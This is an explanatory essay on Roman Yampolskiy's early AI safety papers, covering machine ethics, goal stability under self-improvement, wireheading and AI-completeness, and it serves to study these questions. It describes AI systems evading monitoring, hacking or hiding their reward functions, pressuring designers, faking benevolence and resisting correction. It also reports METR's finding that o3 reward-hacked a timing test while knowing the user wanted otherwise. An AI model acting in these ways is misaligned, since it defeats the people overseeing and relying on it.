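# Roman Yampolskiy's early papers on AI safety engineering, 2011 to 2016

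## The case for AI safety engineering instead of machine ethics

In 2011, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed a field he called AI safety engineering, which would use applied science and engineering to make AI systems safe by design. Yampolskiy came to the subject from computer security. His 2008 doctoral thesis was about detecting intruders by how they behave on a computer, and at Louisville he founded a cybersecurity laboratory and worked on biometrics for software agents and avatars. Joshua Fox, who co-wrote the fuller statement of the proposal with him, was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

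Yampolskiy's early papers propose AI safety engineering as an alternative to machine ethics, research on giving machines the ability to make moral decisions. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes machine ethics from the larger study of how people ought to build and use AI, and traces the field's philosophical foundations to a 2005 symposium. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* followed in 2009, and in 2011 Cambridge University Press published a collection of essays edited by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. Researchers in the field often use a scale by the philosopher James Moor, which *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) summarises. The lowest level consists of machines that merely have ethical effects. Above them, implicit ethical agents have no ethics explicitly added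 to their software, explicit ethical agents use ethical knowledge to reach decisions, and full ethical agents can make moral judgements and justify them. So far only humans count as full ethical agents.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human-level ability or more across most tasks, whereas narrow AI does one job, such as sorting mail. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. The expected route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better version of itself, which then designs a better one, and so on. I. J. Good described this process in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat every human at intellectual work would also design better machines than humans can, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

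Yampolskiy presented the proposal in October 2011 at a conference on the philosophy and theory of artificial intelligence (PT-AI) in Thessaloniki. Springer published the paper in the conference proceedings as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach* (2013, pp. 389–396). The full argument is in an expanded version by Yampolskiy and Fox, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which the philosophy journal *Topoi* put online in August 2012 and printed in 2013. In it, they call for applied science and engineering to supplement philosophy in "a new field which we will term 'AI Safety Engineering.'" Whether or not the phrase was new, they meant it to mark a break with the ethics literature.

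### The argument, premise by premise

Yampolskiy and Fox began by complaining that most papers in machine ethics only dispute which traditional school of ethics, such as Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish, to install in a machine. They also thought these papers covered the wrong range of machines, those at or below human level, because a machine as able as its engineers could continue their work, add hardware to itself and soon surpass human level.

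The complaint about schools of ethics is fair to only some of the work in machine ethics, since not all of it involved choosing a moral code. In 2005 Allen, Wallach and Iva Smit had already distinguished top-down approaches, which start from a moral theory, from bottom-up approaches, in which a machine learns its morality, and from hybrids.

Human norms are inconsistent and vary between societies and between individuals. Yampolskiy and Fox concluded that no single code could satisfy humanity as a whole, and that no one person's or culture's values could stand in for everyone's. This is hard to dispute, but it does not follow that a machine can have no ethics at all. People who disagree about euthanasia agree that a care robot should not let a patient go thirsty. In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons recommend keeping humans in the loop where people disagree about the ethics,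 and Adam Poulsen would limit a robot's moral decisions to situations that its designers have fixed in advance.

Those answers suit a machine that does limited work with a human nearby. For a superintelligence, there is a better argument against machine ethics than people's disagreement about morality. Yampolskiy made it later with Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), they argued that every moral theory proposed so far would have undesirable consequences if a superintelligent machine put it into practice. A machine told to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains until they wanted only what is easy to supply. If Sotala and Yampolskiy are right, even a code that everyone agreed on would fail.

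Rules also leave loopholes. The usual example is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story, under which a robot may not harm humans, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Yampolskiy and Fox warned against learning from fiction, since Asimov needed laws that would fail in interesting ways. They argued that no set of rules covers every situation, that rules interact in ways their writers did not foresee, and that an agent smarter than those writers can find the gaps.

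In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, a companion paper from the same conference, Yampolskiy (2012) imagined a superintelligent machine ordered to "make all people happy". It could kill everyone, since a world without people contains no unhappy ones. It could also lobotomise people, surgically fix smiles on their faces, or give them a daily cocktail of drugs.

Yet "make all people happy" is a goal, not a prohibition, so the example shows that a badly stated goal has loopholes just as a badly stated rule does. It cannot by itself favour goals over rules. Yampolskiy and Fox recognised this problem, writing that a machine that maximised happiness alone might wire people's pleasure centres to an electrical supply. Their remedy was a goal system that takes in all human values at once, which is far more demanding than three laws. Goals do have an advantage in motive, because a machine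 that shares a rule's purpose lacks the reason to look for gaps in it that a machine with other goals would have.

Testing a machine's moral knowledge would not reveal its motive. In 2000 Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a moral Turing test, which a machine passes if it answers moral questions like a human. Yampolskiy and Fox objected that a pass shows that the machine can predict what people would say, but not that it will act accordingly, since a competent fraudster would also pass. They also argued that imitating humans is not good enough because humans do wrong even by their own standards, and cited Allen, Varner and Zinser on this point.

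This premise needs fewer assumptions about the future than any other in the paper, since it holds for every system whose answers and actions can differ. But it is an objection to a test, and machine ethicists who want explicit ethical agents want the ethical knowledge to govern what the machine does, not just its answers. *Machine Ethics*, an article on the design and governance of autonomous systems, also states that to minimise harm, a system must consider the harm its actions might do when choosing between them, which goes beyond traditional product safety.

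In 2009, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care less about what robots want than about whether they obey a law that both humans and robots accept. Yampolskiy and Fox thought that law and trade might be enough to keep the peace in an early period, when machines are roughly our equals. They did not expect this to last, because a superintelligence could evade monitoring, resist punishment and do without anything humans have to offer.

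They also considered whether AIs might become benevolent in order to be trusted. An AI can display its source code, which a human cannot do, so others could verify its dispositions. Weak early AIs might therefore adopt benevolent dispositions because they would benefit from being trusted, and then keep those dispositions as they grew stronger. But if machines get better at faking benevolence faster than people get better at checking for it, the appearance of benevolence does more harm than good.

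Hanson's position has more support than the *Topoi* article acknowledges. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the argument that machines might let humanity retire on its savings, just as younger people don't join together to take the wealth of pensioners, though they could. They answer that machines might have no reason to keep humans around once humans had negligible power. Gains from trade would not protect people either if the machines could eliminate them and replace them with better trading partners.

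The two sides disagree because they expect power to be distributed differently. Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that the state's enforcement loses its significance "if a single intelligence is far more powerful than the entire state". Hanson pictured many machines that need law to keep the peace among themselves. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, pointed out that there are no good examples of algorithms that one could improve indefinitely. Anyone who shares this doubt about self-improvement has little reason to expect a single machine to become more powerful than the state.

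In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers raised the question of whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself that it ought to be good. Yampolskiy and Fox answered that it need not, citing AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, which works with any reward function. The highest degree of intelligence is therefore compatible with any aim, a view that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis.

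They added that such a machine would resist changes to its goals, and borrowed an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he would foresee that he would probably kill after taking it and would judge that outcome by his current values. A machine with any other goal would reason the same way, because changing the goal would make the machine less likely to achieve it. The exception is a machine that already values changing its goals.

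Hutter's model shows that an agent can be intelligent without being good, but not how often this will happen. Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that goals favouring human welfare are a tiny part of the space of possible goals, but engineers do not choose goals from that space at random. The Gandhi example also assumes an agent with settled goals and good foresight. The argument gives a strong reason not to rely on machines becoming more moral, but a weaker reason to expect them to be hostile or indifferent.

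The authors thought that a superintelligence's indifference to people would be enough to cause disaster. Unless it specifically valued human well-being, it would compete with people for the matter and energy they live on, and would win. They concluded that safety must lie in the AI's goals, and that "the AI must want to cooperate". For an AI designed from scratch, engineers would need to define goals that help humanity and preserve them through recursive self-improvement, preferably with a mathematical proof. For an AI modelled on the human brain, they would need to keep humane values from being corrupted.

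This argument by elimination shows that no single external safeguard is sufficient against a vastly superior machine, if such a machine arrives, but it does not show that the safeguards are useless together. In work that Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, Anders Sandberg similarly argued that relying on law and economics alone would be problematic, but that adding them to other approaches would make a strategy more robust.

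### Human-friendly values and the return of ethics

Judging by their abstracts, Yampolskiy came to reject external safeguards between the two papers. In the 2011 abstract he called only two things misguided: allowing machines to make ethical decisions and allowing them to have rights. He asked for systems capable of proving that they are safe. In the later abstract, Yampolskiy and Fox also rejected proposals to limit the harm AIs do by constraining their behaviour, and they asked for systems with "human-friendly values that they provably retain".

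The criticism thus widened from machine ethics to rule-based control in general. The authors still saw a use for isolating an AI from the outside world, as a stopgap until superhuman intelligence arises. By 2015 Yampolskiy gave external controls more credit. He and Sotala counted regulation among the most promising responses for the medium term, and looked to machines that learn human values or have human-like designs for the long term.

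The shift from asking for safe machines to asking for machines with human-friendly values matters more. A machine can be safe, as a guarded saw is, without anyone settling a question in moral philosophy, but giving it human-friendly values requires somebody to determine which values those are. Yampolskiy and Fox had just argued that humanity does not agree on them. They accepted that the answer must rest on common human ethical values, and they even began to rank some, writing that freedom would be part of the machine's goals "subject to the need to preserve other human values". That raises the old ethical question of how much freedom to give up for health or security.

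Others working on the same problem still used the word "ethics." In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which Yampolskiy and Fox cite, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended ideal preference theories as a basis for "a machine ethics" fit for an intelligence explosion. These theories ground value in what people would want if they had better knowledge and reflected under better conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is a similar proposal, in which an AI would work out what humanity would wish if people knew more and thought faster, and would act where those wishes converge. The designers would not have to write a list of values, but they would still have to decide whose wishes count and what to do where the wishes diverge. In the companion paper of 2011, Yampolskiy himself described ethics for superintelligent machines as "one of the most fruitful areas of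 research" on the subject.

In their defence, Yampolskiy and Fox did not want full ethical agents, which deliberate about right and wrong and reach uncertain conclusions. On this reading, people do the moral thinking when they design the machine, which then acts on their conclusions. The distinction is real, and machine ethicists partly accept it. The Andersons, writing in the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, also prefer machines that are not full ethical agents, because they do not want machines to be able to act unethically and want the blame to fall on the designers.

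But this defence conflicts with Yampolskiy and Fox's own argument against rules. If no designer can foresee every situation, then a machine that serves all human values at once will meet cases in which the values conflict and nobody has said which should take priority, so it will have to weigh them itself. Yampolskiy and Fox came close to admitting this when they allowed machines to make serious moral judgements about people, provided that humans were confident, preferably with mathematical certainty, that the judgements matched what humans truly consider ethical. This condition sets a standard for machine ethics to meet rather than replacing machine ethics.

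Miles Brundage gave a more measured criticism in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), which appeared in *Risks of artificial general intelligence*, a special journal issue that also carried a paper by Yampolskiy. Brundage argued that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of any computing agent and the complexity of the world. He also argued that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society.

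Yampolskiy and Fox could agree with all of that, but Brundage's reasons also apply to safety engineering. An engineer who wants a machine to maximise what humans value faces the same disputed subject matter, limits on computation and complicated world, so a guarantee is just as hard to provide. Even without a guarantee, making good behaviour more likely is worth something, particularly for the care robots and vehicles that most machine ethicists had in mind.

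The disagreement is also partly about terminology. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether "machine ethics" has one consistent meaning. Weak versions apply the word "ethical" to things nobody would ordinarily say have an ethics, and strong versions describe moral agents that may not exist yet. Yampolskiy and Fox argued mainly against the strong versions, while much of the practical work has been on weaker ones.

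### Review boards and machines without rights

Since nobody yet knew how to build safe goals, Yampolskiy and Fox wanted to control the research in the meantime. They called AGI research without careful safety design in advance unethical, and proposed review boards like those that have overseen medical and social research at universities since the 1970s. A team of AI experts trained in ethics would decide whether each proposed project was narrow AI or might lead to a full AGI. Narrow work could go ahead. The board could supervise other projects, limit their funding, or ban them partly or completely. Safety research would be encouraged as long as its own risks were proportionate. As a precedent, they cited the Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. Scientists have largely kept those rules, even though breaking them might bring an advantage.

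The scheme depends on sorting proposals correctly before the work begins, and the line between narrow and general AI is not sharp. Sotala and Yampolskiy used the same division in 2015 and admitted in a footnote that they did so only for simplicity. Language models show the difficulty, because a plan to train a better predictor of the next word would have looked like narrow AI to most boards in 2012.

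Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has employee-like access to the company and will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI began a pilot with METR and three other organisations in November 2026, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These outsiders assess a company's models and safeguards with its agreement, whereas the boards proposed in 2012 would have had the power to stop a project before it started.

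Yampolskiy and Fox's other practical proposal concerned robot rights. They denied that intelligent machines should automatically have the rights of persons, and held that engineers should build them without the features that ground such rights. The machines should not desire freedom or social status and should not feel pain. It might also be best not to make them look very human, because people readily see minds in things that resemble them, and this could lead to pressure for civil and political rights. Software is easy to copy, and Yampolskiy and Fox feared that a political system designed to help humans get along with one another would break down if it arbitrarily extended human-like rights to minds that can multiply at will.

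All this assumes that designers can leave out the relevant features. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, disagrees. He expects that an AI that reaches human-level intelligence, including knowledge of social relationships, will reach the status of a person. Yampolskiy and Fox conceded part of this when they discussed research ethics. They wrote that a flexible, general AI might be able to suffer, particularly if its makers modelled it on the human mind, and that many experiments on it would then be unethical. They had denied rights only to machines that lack the characteristics of moral agents or patients, so by their own test a machine that could suffer would have a claim to rights, whatever its designers intended.

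## Keeping a self-improving system's goals intact

If safety has to come from an AI's goals, those goals must survive every change the AI makes to itself. Yampolskiy and Fox made this the "grand challenge" of their new field. They asked for a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. They thought it had to be a stable set of goals, because they expected a superintelligence to get round any rule on its behaviour. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof, which outsiders could check, that it was safe and that any upgrade it designed was safe too. Without such proofs, a safe machine might design an unsafe successor, which would be more capable and more dangerous.

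The two versions of the proposal require different proofs. According to the quotation in Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), the 2011 paper required each generation to prove its own safety. The *Topoi* article added the safety of any upgrade. The abstracts also differ, with Yampolskiy's describing machines that prove themselves safe and the later one describing machines that provably retain human-friendly values. The later wording would allow people to supply the proof, which the earlier wording leaves to the machine. Proving only that the values stay the same guarantees little, because a machine could provably retain bad values.

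### The arithmetic of repeated upgrades

Keeping goals intact over thousands of generations requires each upgrade to be very reliable, as a simple calculation (not from Yampolskiy and Fox) shows. Suppose each upgrade keeps the goals intact with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the goals survive n upgrades is then pⁿ. If p is 0.999, this is about 37% after 1,000 upgrades and about 0.7% after 5,000. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 upgrades, the probability of failure per upgrade must be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

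Real upgrades would hardly be independent. If they all rely on the same checking procedure, they will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where a single flaw determines whether they all fail, the chance of surviving 1,000 upgrades is still 99.9%. The failure rate also need not stay constant. If it started at one in 1,000 and halved with each generation, the total risk would stay below 0.2% however many generations followed.

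In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Yampolskiy compared errors in self-improving software to mutations. Bugs that do not hurt performance are hard to detect, so they can build up over generations until the system malfunctions or misjudges its successors.

Yampolskiy and Fox had a reason to expect few failures, since the AI itself would help preserve its goals. Like Gandhi refusing the pill, it would see that new goals would interfere with its present ones. This makes deliberate changes unlikely but does not prevent accidental ones. After an accidental change, the same motive would lead the AI to protect the wrong goals from people trying to correct them.

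### What a machine can prove about its successor

Hugo de Garis, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel had already argued that the challenge was impossible, or that nobody could prove a solution correct. Yampolskiy and Fox cited them and conceded several obstacles, including complexity. They reasoned that a practical intelligence needs many specialised subsystems, and that design errors increase in proportion to complexity or even exponentially. A single bug would invalidate any guarantee, and new bugs can appear after the design is complete, for instance when a short circuit alters a component. Yampolskiy also noted in 2015 that a proof of safety applies only to particular source code, so every rewrite needs a new proof, though he suspected that slightly altered code would be easier to prove safe than entirely new code.

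Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, poses another obstacle. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is sound if everything it proves is true. Löb's theorem limits what such a system can prove about its own soundness. The system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. A system that proved this for every statement would therefore also prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1, and would be inconsistent.

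A machine that acts only on what it can prove faces a problem when it tries to build a successor that reasons the same way. It cannot foresee every theorem the successor will rely on, so it needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves is true. But the successor uses the same formal system, and Löb's theorem rules out such a proof. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the machine cannot even affirm the soundness of its current reasoning. It could prove the soundness of a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

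There are partial ways around this. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for the same reason, and offers two that avoid the problem. Löb's theorem rules out only blanket trust, so a machine can still prove a specific fact about a specific program, such as that it never deletes a certain file.

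The other difficulty Yampolskiy and Fox conceded concerns decision theories, the formal rules by which an agent chooses between actions. The theories of the time failed when a decision depended on the state of the system making it, as happens when a machine decides whether to rewrite itself. The procrastination paradox, which Yampolskiy described in 2015, illustrates the trouble self-modification can cause. If upgrading later is as good as upgrading now, the machine can postpone the upgrade for ever, even though it has proved the upgrade desirable. In 2012 he and Fox accepted that nobody could yet prove formally that a self-improving system would keep its goals.

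Even a complete proof would not give certainty about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a machine's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistics, because they rest on assumed probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was working on the mathematics of self-modifying agents, also wrote in 2014 that formal proofs about AGI amount only to "especially strong probabilistic evidence".

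### Wireheading

A machine could also keep its goals but defeat their purpose by interfering with how it measures success. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, which Yampolskiy published in 2014 in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* special issue *Risks of artificial general intelligence*, examined wireheading, which means obtaining reward directly without doing what the reward is there to measure. Counterfeiters do something similar when they print money instead of producing anything worth buying. The term goes back to the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the reward centres of rats' brains. The rats pressed a lever to stimulate themselves, lost interest in food and water, and died early.

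Yampolskiy gave two examples from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own heuristics and goals. When Lenat left it running overnight, he often found in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had altered its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Eurisko also rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, so it seemed to deserve credit for everything. A program can fail in these ways without understanding what it is doing, as long as it can edit its own scoring.

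For more capable machines, Yampolskiy listed eight scenarios. In five, the main result is that the machine stops doing its job. It might trigger its own reward signal, swap its goal for an easier one, award itself a million points where it used to get one, repeat some small rewarded action forever, or revise its picture of the world so that part of its reward function no longer applies. The other three are dangerous to people. A machine could turn all the matter in the universe into memory to store a larger score, kill anyone who might interfere with its reward, or alter people so that they are happy with things as they are.

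Machines can also fool themselves by changing what they observe. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied agents that could do this with a "delusion box". Yampolskiy reports their finding that a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns to maximise a reward signal, will readily use the box because the reward is part of what it observes. In related work on self-modification, they found that agents seeking a goal or knowledge would change their own code under pressure from the environment. An agent whose only goal was to preserve its original code would not, but such an agent is of little use as an assistant.

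The paper then reviews the remedies researchers had suggested. Yampolskiy thought several would work for weak machines, but none would work reliably for a superintelligence.

| Proposed remedy | Yampolskiy's verdict |
|---|---|
| Hide, encrypt or hardwire the reward function, as Lenat did with Eurisko | Likely to work below human level. A superintelligence would probably break in, get help from a third party or put pressure on its designers. |
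| Allow changes to the reward function but undo them after a short time | Highly problematic, since a series of temporary changes has the same effect as a permanent one. |
| Give the machine a revulsion against changing its reward function | Has much the same weaknesses as hiding the function. |
| Make the machine indifferent to changes in its goals | Indirect actions and third parties could get round it. |
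| Control machines from outside, as law and religion do with people | Unlikely to work well, though a network of machines might correct its own members. |
| Let machines compete, so that those that wirehead fall behind | Could work up to human level, but a superintelligence may have no competitors. |
| Have the machine learn its utility function from what it observes | It might learn to value the wrong thing. |
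| Tie the utility function to the real state of the world instead of a proxy | Nobody had an obvious way to do it. |

Yampolskiy gave most attention to the view that no remedy is necessary, because a sufficiently intelligent machine will choose not to wirehead. Most researchers in the field believed this by then. Steve Omohundro gave the example of a chess machine whose utility function is the number of games it wins, and which keeps count in its memory. The machine could increase the count directly, but it evaluates that option with its present utility function and leaves the count alone because changing it wins no games. Yampolskiy and Fox had relied on the same reasoning when they expected an AI to protect its own goals.

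Yampolskiy now objected that no machine can perfectly predict the consequences of changing itself. If one in 100 of its decisions about self-modification were wrong, he concluded, a superintelligence would go astray as soon as it started running, because it would make trillions of decisions a second.

That is an overstatement, because few of those trillions of decisions would be about changing the reward function, and some of the mistakes would be harmless refusals of good changes. Yampolskiy pointed out that a real Gandhi who found a pill would not know what it did. A cautious Gandhi would then leave it alone, but a machine that refuses every change it does not fully understand will not improve itself much. If it makes 100 such changes, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

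His other objection is weaker. He suggested that a machine that fully understood its own design might decide its real aim was to fulfil goals in general, and so switch to easier ones. Omohundro's chess machine has no such general aim, so it would have no reason to switch. Yampolskiy's explanation of human wireheading even supports his opponents' view. He thought people turn to drugs because they lack a fixed goal, and that those devoted to a cause are less likely to do so. A machine with an explicit goal seems more like the devoted people.

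The paper ends with machines that do not wirehead but take orders too literally, like the one told to make everyone happy. An online group called the Open-Source Wish Project had tried to word wishes without loopholes. Its version of a wish for immortality took a long paragraph and specified which standard defined a "day", yet the website still listed many corrections. Yampolskiy suggested developing an unambiguous language, but recognised that this would help only with a machine that follows the exact wording. A hostile machine could look for the worst outcome that fits the words, and a benevolent one with common sense would not need precise instructions. He concluded that the answer seemed to be common sense, which a superintelligence might not have.

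He also considered enemies who might reprogram a military robot. He proposed detecting such tampering by profiling the robot's behaviour, much as his doctoral work had profiled people's behaviour to detect intruders.

Yampolskiy concluded in one paper that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for rational self-improving machines above a certain capability. A year later he cited that paper as concluding that such machines "will choose to 'wirehead'", which is a stronger claim than its arguments support.

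### Where the two problems stand

Today's models sometimes pursue a score instead of the task, much as Eurisko did. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR reported that when it asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program, the model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked about such behaviour, the model acknowledged that it was not what the user wanted. In 2014 Yampolskiy had written that simple AIs wirehead because they do not understand their true goal. The o3 case shows that a model can identify what people want and still pursue the score. Omohundro's argument still holds, because his chess machine's actual goal is to win games, but it applies only if engineers can give a machine the goal they intend.

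In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) define a gate as a program that must accept or reject each proposed upgrade to a self-improving system in a finite time. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof uses an upgrade that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way.

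A gate that accepts an upgrade only with a valid proof of improvement never lets a bad one through, but Moser and colleagues showed that it must also reject infinitely many real improvements. This result does not rule out meeting the grand challenge, which requires only that no unsafe upgrade gets through. The theorem also does not cover a gate that consults a human.

Most real tests run for a limited time, which avoids the theorem but creates a different weakness. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of upgrades in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. For example, a program might solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly to count, so it scores zero. Each upgrade makes it solve one task fast enough to count and stop solving another. After five upgrades, the measured score has risen from zero to five, while the number of tasks the program can solve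 has fallen from ten to five. The failures are far from independent, since the time limit hides all of them. Retesting with a longer limit would reveal the loss. The series is a mathematical construction, not a record of a real system, but it doesn't require the machine to be hostile or deceptive.

Writing and checking long proofs is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2012. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians have been able to state precisely since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But a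 checker confirms only that a proof establishes a particular statement, and nobody has a formal definition of "safe" for an AI acting in the world.

Without such a definition, companies have to argue from evidence. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR examined the claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training, and that reason weakens as models become more capable.

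Yampolskiy later stopped believing that the proof he had asked for was possible. In a 2016 paper that quotes his challenge, he argued that every proof needs a verifier, which needs another verifier to check it, and so on without end. He added that a program may be "proven correct" and still not do what its makers intended. He concluded that AI was "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe". The endless chain of verifiers affects all of mathematics, however, and he allowed that verification could provide as much assurance as people were willing to pay for.

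Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, went further and concluded that the control problem "is not solvable". He meant the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepted that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses. He thought people could at best make superintelligence safer, which he considered insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake. If only complete safety is acceptable, even one failure in 100,000 upgrades is too many, and the challenge of 2011 never had a solution. People willing to accept some risk still have a reason to work on reducing it.

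## Classifying AI problems and AI dangers

The review boards that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed would have had to tell narrow AI from general AI, and nobody had a precise way to do it. In 2012 Yampolskiy proposed a classification of the problems that machines work on, which would at least show which ones need a human-level machine. In a conference paper, *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, he hoped that the classification would allow "even faster progress" towards an intelligent machine. This was an odd hope, because that same year he and Fox called AGI research without advance safety design unethical. Springer published an extended version of the paper as a book chapter, *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness* (2012).

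### The human oracle and three classes of problem

His model was NP-completeness, a concept from computational complexity theory. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as large sudokus. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can efficiently convert every other problem in NP into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

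Yampolskiy credits Fanya Montalvo with proposing the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s. By 1991 the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, applied it to problems that nobody could solve without first building a human-level AI. Its examples were seeing and understanding language as well as a human does.

Others had also tried to formalize the idea. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues were working on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. They called a problem hard if some fraction of humans could solve it, no current program could, and the AI community agreed that such a program would be difficult to find. Yampolskiy remarked that under this definition, researchers decide by consensus which problems are hard. Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, included a human in the model of computation and classified problems by how much effort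 they require from the human and the machine.

In complexity theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question on request, however difficult the question is. Building on earlier work, Yampolskiy described a human oracle that takes in a string of symbols, returns another string, and can do whatever any human mind can do. He called this version HumanBest and proposed another, HumanAverage, which returns the average decision of all human minds. Computers may help the people inside the oracle only by converting formats, for instance by playing a string of ones and zeros as the video it encodes.

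An AI problem is any problem that the human oracle can solve. The papers then define three classes:

- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and some polynomial-time algorithm can convert any AI problem into it. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input.
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time. Humans need not be able to solve it themselves.
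- A problem is AI-easy if a computer could solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

The term "AI-easy" is misleading because it covers every AI problem, including the AI-complete ones. A computer with an oracle for a problem can solve that problem by querying the oracle.

### From the Turing test to other problems

The first completeness proof in such a theory has to cover every problem in the class at once. Yampolskiy chose Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The test counts as an AI problem because it demands human-level performance, which the human oracle supplies by definition. Any other problem the oracle can solve has an input string and an output string, so the judge can send the input as a question and expect the output as the answer. Copying out the question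 takes little time, so every AI problem converts efficiently into a question in the test.

The argument has a gap, because a machine passes the Turing test by answering as a person would, and people often don't know the answer. If the judge asked for a proof that only one living mathematician could find, HumanBest would supply it, but almost anyone else would say they had no idea, and a machine that said the same would pass. The conversion works for HumanBest only if the judge compares the machine with the best human at each task, which is a much harder test than Turing's.

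Once one problem is complete, others follow if the test converts into them. The direction matters. Sending the machine a picture in code and asking what it shows converts picture description into the Turing test, which the first proof already covers. To show that picture description is AI-complete, the conversion has to run from the test to the picture. Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs*, listed describing and explaining a random image as an AI-complete task without giving a conversion, but one can be built on the pattern of his others:

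1. A simple program receives the judge's message and adds it to a record of the conversation.
2. The program draws a cartoon of two people talking, with the whole conversation in speech bubbles and an empty bubble for the next reply.
3. It passes the cartoon to an oracle for picture description, which explains everything a person could work out from the picture, including what belongs in the empty bubble.
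4. It sends those words to the judge.

The program's own steps take time roughly proportional to the length of the conversation, and the oracle handles everything that requires intelligence. If the oracle succeeds, the program passes the test. Describing pictures is therefore at least as hard as passing the test, and since people can describe pictures, the task is AI-complete.

But this depends on how much "describing" includes. Software that reports "a cartoon with an empty speech bubble" has described the picture correctly but is useless for the test. A 1992 encyclopedia that Yampolskiy quotes sets the same condition for vision, calling it AI-complete "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough".

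The proviso weakens Yampolskiy's proposed use for such tasks, which was to let an inventor prove that they had built a human-level AI without revealing its design. The machine could describe 100 billion images in two minutes, more than all of humanity could manage, while people graded a random sample. But a fast image describer with no other abilities might do just as well.

Yampolskiy worked out conversions for two other problems. A program with an oracle for question answering could pass the test by turning each of the judge's messages into a question, as long as questions may refer back to earlier ones. He thought machines such as IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could already handle questions that stand alone. The conversion for speech understanding follows from the one for question answering, because existing software can read the questions aloud.

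Chess fails because a board position holds too little information to encode most questions a judge might ask. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 pieces (six kinds in two colours), so a position carries fewer than 240 bits, about as much as 30 typed characters.

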